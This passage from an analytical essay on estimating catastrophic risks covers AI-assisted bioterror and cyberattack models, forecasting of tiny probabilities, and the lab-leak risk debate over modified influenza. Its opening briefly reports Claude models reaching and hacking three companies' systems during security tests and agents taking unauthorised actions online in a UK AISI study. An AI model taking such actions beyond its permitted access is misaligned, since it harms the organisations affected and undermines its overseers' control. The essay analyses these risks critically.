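Neither assumption is very safe. Anthropic's first three incidents all came from one mistake, which gave the models internet access they were not supposed to have, and the company found them because it went looking after the Hugging Face case. News Anyway's *Claude Models Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests, Anthropic Reveals* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. If one affected organisation in three notices, a count based on complaints would miss two thirds of the cases. But three organisations is a tiny sample, consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so the true number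 of cases could be anywhere from 1.1 to more than 100 times the count.

The incident rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs in its first review, or about one in 23,500. Cross cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, but they don't contradict each other, because the tests were different and most of Anthropic's runs may have given the model no opportunity to reach a real system. A forecast of harm would need a different denominator, the number of times companies and customers use agents in ordinary work.

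To get from precursors to catastrophe, an analyst multiplies two numbers:

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

The eight cases give a rough estimate of how often precursors occur, and they are strong evidence against a rate of only one a decade. They provide very little information about the chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe. None of the eight is known to have killed anyone, but eight cases without a catastrophe rule out only a chance above 31%, at 95% confidence. If the true chance is one in 1,000, 10.7 precursors a year would lead to a catastrophe about once a century. If it is one in a million, they would lead to one about every 94,000 years. Counting precursors more accurately would do little to narrow that range.

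Ranking the cases by damage and fitting a power law would not help much either. No agreed scale exists for comparing a few hundred rows of exposed data with a hijacked wiki. Even with one, a power-law index of 1.3 estimated from eight events would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.2. The chance that a case does at least 1,000 times as much damage as the smallest could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4 million.

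## How much does a model of an AI-assisted attack change when its inputs change?

As far as anyone knows, no lone attacker has ever started an epidemic, so analysts have no past cases to fit a curve to. They can instead divide such an attack into steps and estimate each one. Righetti did this in a report for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation that studies AI policy. Several AI companies test whether their systems could help someone make a biological weapon, and he wanted to know what a worrying result would imply about deaths.

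His model covers attacks by one person or a very small group, and multiplies six factors:

people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × chance of spread × deaths = expected deaths a year

The first factor is the number of people with a given education and enough money. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a virus if they had the equipment and nobody interfered. Operational success is the share of those who would also manage everything outside the laboratory without the authorities stopping them. Intent is the share who would put at least a month of work into such an attack in a given year. The chance of spread is the probability that a release kills at least 10,000 people. The last factor is the average death toll of a release that does.

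Righetti rates the evidence for each factor:

| Factor | Evidence | Main basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| People | High | Degree statistics, scaled up from the United States |
| Laboratory success | Low | The judgement of experts, who disagree |
| Operational success | Medium | Failure rates of other plots and crimes |
| Intent | Low | Rates of other kinds of violence |
| Chance of spread | Low | Private conversations with experts |
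| Deaths | High | Records of natural epidemics |

The number of people is mostly arithmetic. About 435,000 Americans a year earn a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. He multiplies this by 25 year groups, by 0.6 to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million. For the chance of spread, he multiplies three judgements (40%, 50% and 80%) to get 16%, which he rounds to 20%. Every toll in the model is proportional to this chance, so rounding it raises all of them by a quarter.

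### Two scenarios and three groups

Without further help from AI, Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance a year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, and 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% credible interval of 146 to 35,000. In his main AI scenario, a future system raises the share of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory by ten percentage points in one test, and in another helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. Before any new safeguards, the chance of an epidemic rises to about 1% a year and expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year, with an interval of 1,200 to 305,000.

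He makes separate estimates for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, for science graduates and for everyone else with enough money. The table uses the inputs from his summary, and the arrows show what changes in the AI scenario. The last row is the product of all six factors, with a 20% chance of spread and 2.5 million deaths.

| | Biologists | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
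| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
| Intent per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected deaths a year | 3,000 → 6,000 | 1,000 → 21,800 | 300 → 6,600 |

The row for operational success in the report's summary seems to be mislabelled. The summary describes it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body of the report gives almost the same figure for biologists, 65%, as their success rate, and explains that they would find this stage easier than others would. Taken literally, the label would give science graduates a success rate of 67% instead of 33%, and the AI scenario 1.47 million capable graduates instead of 726,000. The success rate for graduates also varies within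 the report. It is 33% in the summary, 26% in later tables and 50% in one passage, which would give 726,000, 572,000 and 1.1 million capable graduates respectively.

The last row adds up to 4,300 deaths a year without AI and 34,400 with it, about twice Righetti's headline figures. The main reason is that his headline tolls are medians of 100,000 simulated results, although he calls them expected deaths, while the 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is close to a mean. His interval for that factor is 100,000 to 10 million, and a lognormal distribution with that interval has a median of 1 million and a mean of 2.7 million.

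The headline figures are medians, so they understate expected harm, which is a mean. If the simulated tolls are roughly lognormal, their intervals imply means about four times the medians, or 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the reported 12,000.

### Which inputs matter in which scenario

A 1% rise in either the chance of spread or the deaths per epidemic raises total expected deaths by 1% in both scenarios. The other factors differ by group, so their effect depends on each group's share of the total. Without AI, biologists account for 70% of the expected deaths in the table, so a 1% rise in their intent rate raises the total by 0.7%. The same rise among science graduates adds about 0.2%. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for 63% of deaths and biologists for 18%, so the total is more sensitive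 to the graduates' intent rate. Researchers who analyzed only today's risk would therefore focus on biologists, even though science graduates would matter more if AI improves.

The rise from 4,300 to 34,400 deaths combines several changes. Raising only the science graduates' laboratory success, from 1% to 11%, accounts for a third of the increase, bringing the total to 14,200. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI that helps graduates would also double the biologists' success and multiply other people's by ten, and that graduates and other people would be twice as likely to try because they would expect to succeed. These assumptions are plausible, but the laboratory trial that defines the scenario would measure only the graduates' success.

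The second test in the scenario, on attack plans, doesn't change any number in the model. He assumes that two effects cancel, so operational success stays the same. AI would help with planning, but the people who now got through the laboratory stage would be less able, on average, than the few who could before.

### Changing the intent rate

In the AI scenario, 20 million × 11% × 33% makes about 726,000 capable science graduates. Each attempt by one of them carries 500,000 expected deaths (a 20% chance of 2.5 million). What remains is how many of them would try. Righetti approaches this through reference classes, which are groups of similar events whose frequency is better known, and they lead to very different tolls:

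| Intent rate per million a year | Source of the rate | One attempt every | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Overall conclusion of the appendix | 1,380 years | 360 |
| 0.0025 | Plots to kill US presidents, as the appendix counts them | 550 years | 900 |
| 0.01 | Known attempts to obtain weapons of mass destruction | 138 years | 3,600 |
| 0.06 | The model's AI scenario | 23 years | 21,800 |
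| 0.1 | Plots to kill US presidents, as the main text counts them | 14 years | 36,000 |

Choosing a rate of 0.1 per million instead of 0.01 adds more than 32,000 expected deaths a year, although the two rates differ by only nine in 100 million. The absence of attempts would hardly help to choose between them. The probability that none of these graduates would make an attempt in ten years is 93% at the lower rate and 48% at the higher one.

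The two figures for presidential plots come from the same 32 plots since the Second World War. The main text divides 32 by 400 million person-years, which gives 0.08 per million, or roughly 0.1. The appendix assumes an average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years, or about 14 billion person-years, which gives a rate of one in 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix's arithmetic is right, so the main text seems to have turned "one in 400 million" into "32 in 400 million". This error multiplies the toll from this reference class by 40.

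It may also have affected the headline estimate. The model's baseline rate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is about midway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. If Righetti chose it as a compromise, the corrected midpoint would be 0.005, a sixth of the rate he used. He also says that the public record probably leaves out many plots, which is a reason to keep a higher figure.

How an analyst averages uncertain rates can matter as much as which reference class they choose. One calculation in the appendix starts from the number of Americans whose beliefs might justify such an attack and estimates how many of them would act. Its simulations average 0.46 attempts a year among 210 million adults, or one attempt per 460 million person-years. Averaging the person-years per attempt across the same simulations gives 9.8 billion, which makes attempts seem 21 times rarer, because a few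 simulations with almost no attempts have very long waiting times. Expected harm depends on the average number of attempts a year.

### Why the intent rate is the hardest input to improve

Researchers can measure laboratory success by giving people a task and counting how many finish it. They can't create the intent to kill in an experiment, so they have to estimate it from past behaviour, much of which never becomes public. In Righetti's example, the United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

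Even a complete list of past plots would need interpretation, because most of the plotters wanted other weapons. For his report, the researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed cases since 1970 and judged which groups or people might have tried to cause an epidemic if it had been feasible. She found one strong candidate and six possible ones, and expected about 2.5 of the seven to be real cases. Adding or removing one case would therefore change the rate by 40%.

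Past intent may also be a poor guide to future intent. Terrorism comes in waves, and jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. If AI made success more likely, more people might try, and a widely reported attack might inspire others. The AI scenario doubles the intent rate of science graduates for this reason, but no data show that doubling is more accurate than no change or a tenfold increase. Several of the report's reviewers left the rate unchanged because they thought any increase was too speculative.

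Righetti doesn't expect further research to narrow the range by much. He thinks governments may be able to do better, since they have records of plots the public never hears about.

Uncertainty about intent matters more if AI also makes people more capable. In the simulations, the median toll stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only the science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rate rises to one per million. If both rise, the median toll is above 100,000.

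The ratio of the toll with AI to the toll without it is less sensitive than either toll, because errors that affect both scenarios cancel. If the true chance of spread is half what he assumes, both tolls halve and the ratio stays the same. His 90% interval for the graduates' baseline intent rate is 0.003 to 0.3 per million. Across that interval, with the inputs in the table and the same doubling in the AI scenario, the toll with AI ranges from 14,800 to 230,000, a factor of nearly 16. The ratio ranges from 4.3 to 17, a factor of four.

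### What a laboratory trial can settle

An experiment could improve the weak evidence on some of the factors, including laboratory success. Righetti defines his trigger, the rise of ten percentage points, by a hypothetical randomised trial. A hundred science graduates would have three months, a budget and a cash incentive to complete the whole task. Some would have the best available AI systems, set up not to refuse requests, and the others would have the internet and AI no better than the models of 2023. If 1% of the second group succeeded, 11% of the first group would have to succeed to reach the trigger.

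A trial of that size could easily miss a real effect. With 50 people in each group, a true rise from 1% to 11% would produce about five or six successes with AI and usually none without it. The difference would be statistically significant on a standard test only about a third of the time. He does require that another group repeat the result.

In February 2026, researchers reported a randomised trial of this general kind, with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. If the groups were almost equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without, and the 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven.

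This is fairly good evidence that those models did not reach the ten-point trigger in that setting, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. In the attack model, a seven-point rise in the graduates' laboratory success rate, from 1% to 8%, would raise the expected deaths they contribute from 1,000 a year to about 8,000, even if nobody's intent changed. The trial can't distinguish a rise of that size from no rise. It also didn't test later models, which may help novices more.

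The trial's group without AI had a success rate of 6.6%, well above the model's assumption of 1% for science graduates without AI. Putting 6.6% into the model would raise these graduates' baseline contribution from 1,000 to 6,500 deaths a year, a larger change than many plausible effects of AI. But the trial's tasks may have been easier than the complete task in Righetti's definition, and volunteers for a laboratory study may be more able than the average graduate.

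Trials with paid participants may also overstate what attackers would achieve, since many attackers would give up. Righetti estimates that only 32% of those who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. His scenario still applies the trial's ten-point rise to the whole group. If only those who persisted for three months benefited, the overall rise would be 3.2 points, and the expected toll from attacks by science graduates in the AI scenario would be 8,300 deaths a year instead of 21,800.

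### What the reviewers changed

Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed a draft of the report and entered their own numbers into the model. They could then override its result if they thought the model had left something out.

| | Without AI | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, chance of an epidemic a year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Reviewers, chance of an epidemic a year | 0.1% | 0.6% |
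| Righetti, deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, deaths a year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

GovAI's web page for Righetti's report gives 0.1% and 0.6% as his own conclusion, along with about 10,000 deaths a year. In the PDF, those percentages are the reviewers' medians, and his own estimate is an increase from 0.15% to about 1%, with 12,000 additional deaths. The web page's cost figure is higher, at $120 billion compared with $100 billion in the PDF. The PDF contains the calculations behind its figures, so it is the version to cite.

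The reviewers' agreement with the author is weaker evidence than it looks because they had read his reasoning and estimates before giving their own. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey whose respondents had not seen his figures, the closest comparable medians were higher, at 0.3% and about 2%.

The intervals in the table also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. Each end is the median of the reviewers' answers for that end, so the interval shows only how uncertain a typical reviewer was. For some inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% interval lay above another's. Uncertainty grew with each stage of the calculation. The typical interval covered one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

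The reviewers differed more from the author on the effect of AI than on the current risk. The median subject expert thought that AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, while the author's estimate rose from 89,000 to 981,000. The experts' median estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, although their median chance of an epidemic tripled. Those two results don't fit together as a single forecast, which is possible because the median answer to each question can come from a different expert. To learn how much individual experts think AI matters, a reader would need each expert's ratio rather than the ratio of the medians.

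### Cyberattack models with simulated experts

Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to start from data on real attacks. In work led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues published nine models in December 2025, covering attacks that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the four factors described earlier, from the number of attackers to the damage per attack. The baseline figures come from sources such as security companies and police forces, and most date from before attackers made much use of AI. One expert checked each model.

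The researchers estimated the effect of AI using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. One contains 40 hacking exercises, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. An estimator looks at the hardest exercise an AI system can solve and judges how a system of that ability would change each factor. Neither benchmark tests how well a system manipulates people, so for phishing the estimator has to infer that skill from technical ones.

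An attack with a series of steps fails if any step fails, so small changes in the chance of success at each step can compound. If an attack has eight steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 70% to 80%, the overall chance of success rises from 5.8% to 16.8%. An estimator who thought AI would raise each step only to 75% would put the overall chance at 10%.

Nine models with many steps need a lot of estimates, and experts' time is limited. The panel of nine security experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware model, and revised its figures after a discussion. For the other eight models, AI systems made the estimates in place of the experts, and one human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

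Murray and colleagues compared simulated experts with a human panel on the ransomware model. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts often expected AI to increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage by much less than the human panel did. The gap between their totals widened as the benchmark tasks got harder, so it was largest for the most capable AI systems.

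The simulated experts were also more certain than the human panel, which could lower their mean loss even where the medians matched. Simulated experts based on the same AI system may repeat one another's mistakes, so adding more of them could make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

In the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased expected losses in seven scenarios. If simulated experts are too cautious in general, the real increases may be larger. But the simulated experts were compared with the human panel on only one kind of ransomware attack, so we can't tell whether they make the same error about espionage or attacks on power stations. The human panel could also be wrong, so the comparison measures only how closely the two groups agree. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

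Later data could show which panel was closer. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, researchers will know to review the model. For biological attacks, they note, the absence of recent cases sets only an upper limit on the risk. By the rule of three, 50 years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would show that the yearly chance is below about 6%. Righetti estimates this chance at 0.15% without AI and about 1% with it. The chance of 50 years without such an epidemic would be 93% at the first rate and 59% at the second.

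## How well do people judge very small probabilities?

When neither trials nor records can settle a probability, someone has to estimate it by judgement. Most people have little practice with numbers like one in a million, and their answers can depend heavily on how an interviewer asks the question.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which covers a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity and a survey of 912 college graduates. The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 6% for the tournament's experts and 1% for its superforecasters. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and asked them for odds instead of percentages, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

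With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. These two estimates came from asking the public in two different ways, and they differ by a factor of 750,000. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of six.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the odds or the examples made the difference. Either could have affected the answers. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which already means 80 million expected deaths, so anyone who wants to go lower has to use decimals. With examples of rare events, people can compare extinction with a freak accident, and those who think extinction is less likely will give a smaller number. A study with two more groups, one given odds without examples and the other given percentages with examples, could separate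 the effects.

The lower answer isn't necessarily the better one. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so its chance of dying out in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 would be about 1 in 13,000. The public's second answer is more than 1,000 times lower, even though this baseline excludes dangers that people have created. Most respondents probably had no firm number in mind.

Skilled forecasters can also get different answers to the same question by using different methods. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the chance that a volcanic eruption would kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten. The group got 1.5% to 5% by counting past eruptions that might kill that many today. It got 0.094% to 0.48% by working from the frequency of large eruptions and the chance that one reaches a city or disrupts a wide region. The group trusted the second method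 more, but settled on 0.2% to 2%.

### Overweighted or ignored

Psychologists have studied small probabilities mostly through choices between gambles. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people either 5 Israeli pounds for certain or a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000. The two are worth the same on average, but 72% chose the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. In both cases people acted as if the 1-in-1,000 chance were larger than it is, which may help explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

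Another pair of questions in that paper is more relevant to expected harm. When people chose between a 90% chance of winning 3,000 and a 45% chance of winning 6,000, 86% chose the smaller, more likely prize. When the chances of winning the same prizes were 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% chose the larger prize. The smaller prize was twice as likely in both questions, but people seem to have given that difference little weight when both chances were tiny.

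In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve to choices of this kind. For losses, the weight that a typical person gives to a probability p is

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model of how people weigh probabilities, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%. When the probability p is tiny, the weight is close to p^0.69, so its elasticity is 0.69, compared with one for expected harm. Doubling a tiny probability therefore raises the weight by only 61%. The curve would give a one-in-a-million chance a weight of 72 in a million, but the smallest probability in their experiment was 1%. They had written in 1979 that people may either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them, so no single curve is likely to describe how people treat probabilities that small.

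The weight people give a small probability when making a choice is different from their belief about how large it is. Someone can know that the chance of a harm is exactly one in 1,000 and still pay too much to avoid it. Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested beliefs in 1978 by asking people how many Americans die each year from various causes. People tended to overestimate rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimate common ones, such as strokes. The researchers told some people that about 1,000 Americans a year died from electrocution and others that about 50,000 died in motor accidents. Those who heard the smaller number gave lower estimates for other causes.

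The bias can reverse when people learn from experience. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, participants learned about two gambles by sampling their outcomes, typically about 15 times in all, and then chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than they should. Part of the reason is that small samples often miss rare outcomes. In seven draws from one gamble, an outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear 48% of the time. A laboratory worker who has gone years without an accident may therefore underrate the danger, while someone who has read a vivid account of an accident may overrate it.

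### Experts on AI and epidemics

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if large language models (LLMs) gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists in a test of solving laboratory problems.

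Even if every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the supposition would raise the expected toll from 300 deaths a year to 1,500.

The medians don't show how far apart the experts' answers were. The median of 46 answers lies between the 23rd and 24th when they are ranked by size. If ten of the experts above the median had answered 10%, the median would still be 0.3%, but the average would be at least 2.2%.

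The Forecasting Research Institute has been able to check one set of related forecasts. Before researchers reported the randomised laboratory trial described earlier, the institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict how the novices would do. According to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, about 7% succeeded without AI and about 5% with it. The superforecasters' predictions were closer than those of the specialists in biosecurity and virology.

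These results give some reason to discount expert predictions about what AI can do for a novice. They are weaker evidence about the 0.3% estimate, because succeeding in a laboratory is only one step towards an epidemic, and forecasters who do well with probabilities near 10% may do badly with much smaller ones. After seeing the results, most respondents lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly.

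### Pooling several forecasts

Decision-makers with several forecasts usually want to combine them into one number. Three Samotsvety members gave estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for the chance that an accidental biological or chemical disaster would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. The arithmetic mean of these estimates (their sum divided by three) is 4.3%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 2.5%.

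Samotsvety usually takes the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converts the result back into a probability. For these three forecasts that gives 2.6%, the figure in the group's discussion, although its summary table has 2.4%. The choice of average matters more when the forecasts are further apart:

| Cause of more than a million deaths in a year | Individual forecasts | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
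|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical accident | 10%, 2%, 0.8% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| AI | 40%, 35%, 16%, 10%, 2%, 1% | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Alien invasion | 0.1%, 0.0001%, 0.00000025% | 0.00014% | 0.033% |

For alien invasion, the arithmetic mean of the three forecasts is about 250 times the geometric mean. Nearly all of the arithmetic mean comes from the forecast of 0.1%, so lowering the other two, however far, would barely change it. The geometric mean of three small forecasts has an elasticity of one third with respect to each, so reducing the lowest forecast by a factor of 1,000 reduces the mean by a factor of ten.

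Forecasters who want to dismiss a question can therefore have a large effect on a geometric mean. When asked about the chance that the universe is a computer simulation and that someone will shut it down, one Samotsvety member called the idea unfalsifiable and promised to "add more zeros". The four answers were 3%, 1%, 0.1% and less than 0.001%. Adding three more zeros to the last answer would cut the geometric mean from 0.13% to about 0.02%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 1%.

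A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* avoids this by leaving out zeros before averaging, but that removes the most optimistic people and raises the result.

### A 1.6% risk or a 10% risk?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, shows how much can depend on this choice. It surveyed 42 people, recruited through forums where AI risk is a common topic, on the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe caused by an AI system outside human control. The steps were adapted from Carlsmith's report. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

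The author then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by randomly picking a respondent's answer separately for each of the six questions and multiplying the answers together. About a third of the results were below 1% and just over half were below 3%, but about one in 20 was 50% or more. The geometric mean of the odds gave 1.6%, the essay's headline figure.

The essay attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to uncertainty. If one of the six answers is low, the product is low however high the others are. But as with the widened versions of Carlsmith's own probabilities, this makes low results common without lowering the average risk. The 5,000 forecasts have an arithmetic mean of about 9.6%, and the product of the six arithmetic averages should be about the same because the computer drew each answer independently. The 18.7% is higher because it was calculated from geometric means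 of odds, which push high probabilities higher.

Mixing the respondents' answers has an effect of its own. The author later multiplied each person's own six answers together, with these results:

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each person's own six answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

People who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, and mixing different people's answers at random removes that correlation. Suppose one person gives 20% for each of six steps and another gives 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 0.006% and 53%, with an arithmetic mean of 27%. Mixing their answers at random before multiplying lowers the mean to 2.8%.

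The headline figure also depends on a few extreme answers. When the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Answers of 0% and 100% have no usable odds, so the author changed them to 1% and 99%. As a result, someone who answered 0.1% counted as more confident than someone who answered 0%.

Critics objected that a person betting on the outcome should use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities across the possible worlds. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 ships. Half have a 20% chance of sinking this year and half have a 0.002% chance, but nobody can tell which are which. About 100 ships will sink, so the fair price for insuring each ship is based on the arithmetic mean, a 10% risk. The geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of 0.22%, and an insurer who used it would collect only enough to replace about two ships.

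In two large comparisons on questions with known answers, pooling forecasts with the geometric mean of odds gave more accurate predictions than using the arithmetic mean or the median. Pooling this way also means that if every forecaster updates correctly on the same new evidence, the pooled forecast does too. These are reasons to use the geometric mean to combine several people's readings of the same evidence, though questions with known answers seldom involve chances of one in a million.

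The objection is right about expected harm. Once an analyst has decided how likely each level of risk is, the expected toll depends on the arithmetic mean of those levels, because an expected toll is itself a mean and not a median. If the essay's 5,000 results represent possible worlds, as its author treats them, the number of people at risk should be multiplied by 9.6%, although 17.3% better reflects what the respondents believed. The essay could still be right that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

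However, an arithmetic mean is only as good as its weights. Weighting three forecasters equally means assigning each a one-in-three chance of being right, and few people would give those odds to the forecaster who put the probability of an alien invasion at 0.1%. An analyst who doubts that forecast can give it a weight of 1%, which makes the average about 0.001%. That is still seven times the geometric mean, but others can see the weight and dispute it.

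### Two estimates for laboratory-made influenza

Experts can also disagree enormously while using the same formula. In the early 2010s, researchers including Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued against creating such viruses. They multiplied the yearly chance that a worker catches the virus, the chance that the infection starts a pandemic, and the number of deaths.

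To estimate the chance of a laboratory infection, Lipsitch and Inglesby used American reports from 2004 to 2010, which list four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.2% a year. They put the chance of onward spread at 5% to 60%, so the chance of a pandemic was about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. If a pandemic infected 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and killed 1% to 60% of those infected, it would kill between about 20 million and 1.6 billion. Their *Erratum* (2015) gives the corrected result of 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

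Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), replied that an accident with onward spread would happen in his laboratory far less than once in 33 billion years. Comparing the low ends or the high ends of the two ranges, his probability is about 40 million times lower. The whole difference comes from eight changes:

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis |
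|---|---|---|
| Ten workers instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Size of his laboratory |
| Fewer than one infection instead of four | 4 | None of the reported infections was viral |
| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccinated workers | 2.9 | 65% protection in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | 80% protection in earlier studies |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 | His assumption, citing earlier studies |
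| Quarantine | 100 | One contact instead of about 100 |
| The virus spreads less well in people | 2 | His assumption, citing ferret experiments |

The first five reduce the chance of an infection from 0.2% a year to one in a million. The last three reduce the chance of onward spread to between 2.5 and 30 in a million. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, Fouchier's probabilities would give at most 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year. He also thought those tolls were unrealistically high, partly because doctors miss mild cases of bird flu and so overstate the share of patients who die.

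He had good reason to adjust the figures, since a vaccinated worker using sealed cabinets is surely safer than the average worker in the American reports. But he acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each precaution works, and he called his factor of ten for equipment and training an assumption. He also declared that he worked in the field and held a patent related to influenza viruses.

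In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby challenged his use of a record without viral infections. They used the rule of three to show that, even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, a record with no infections would be consistent with an infection rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year, only slightly below the 0.2% they had started from. They added that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in other countries, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

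The two sides also disagreed about the denominator. Fouchier counted everyone with access to a laboratory, including people who might rarely enter it. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred to count hours actually worked. Laboratories run by an American government institute had three known infections in 634,500 hours, or about a 1% risk per full-time year of roughly 2,000 hours. That is 100,000 times Fouchier's figure of one in ten million per worker per year, though it comes from laboratories without all of his precautions.

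Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, compared Fouchier's estimate of one in a million per laboratory-year with the figure of two in 1,000 from official statistics. Fouchier's *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) objected that Klotz had not explained how to adjust the official figure for the precautions in Fouchier's laboratory. The official figure is an average from other laboratories, so the objection is fair, but it doesn't supply the measurements needed for that adjustment.

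The two factors of 100 account for more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and they are among the least certain. Dividing the risk by 100 because a quarantined worker meets one person instead of 100 is correct only if a partner at home is as likely to catch the virus as an average contact, and a partner is probably much more likely to catch it.

The precautions can also fail together. Fouchier considered an unnoticed exposure unlikely, because staff and electronic alarms monitor the equipment. But a worker who doesn't notice an exposure gets neither the drugs nor the quarantine. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, his estimate would rise about fiftyfold, to one escape in roughly 650 million years. If those workers also shed as much virus as anyone else, it would rise 5,000-fold, to one in about 7 million years, which is still thousands of times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's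 estimate. Much of Fouchier's figure depends on the assumption that workers notice exposures, and regular blood tests could provide evidence about it by showing whether workers have had missed infections.

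## What if the form of the calculation is wrong?

Fouchier estimated an average of more than 33 billion years between escapes from his laboratory, over twice the age of the universe. Even if every number in his calculation were right, he might have overlooked a way for the virus to get out, and the chance that he did is surely greater than one in 33 billion. Analysts use the term "model error" for a mistake in the form of a calculation rather than in the numbers put into it.

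Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for it. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. In their example, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening.

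| | Chance that this is the case | Chance of catastrophe if so | Contribution to the total |
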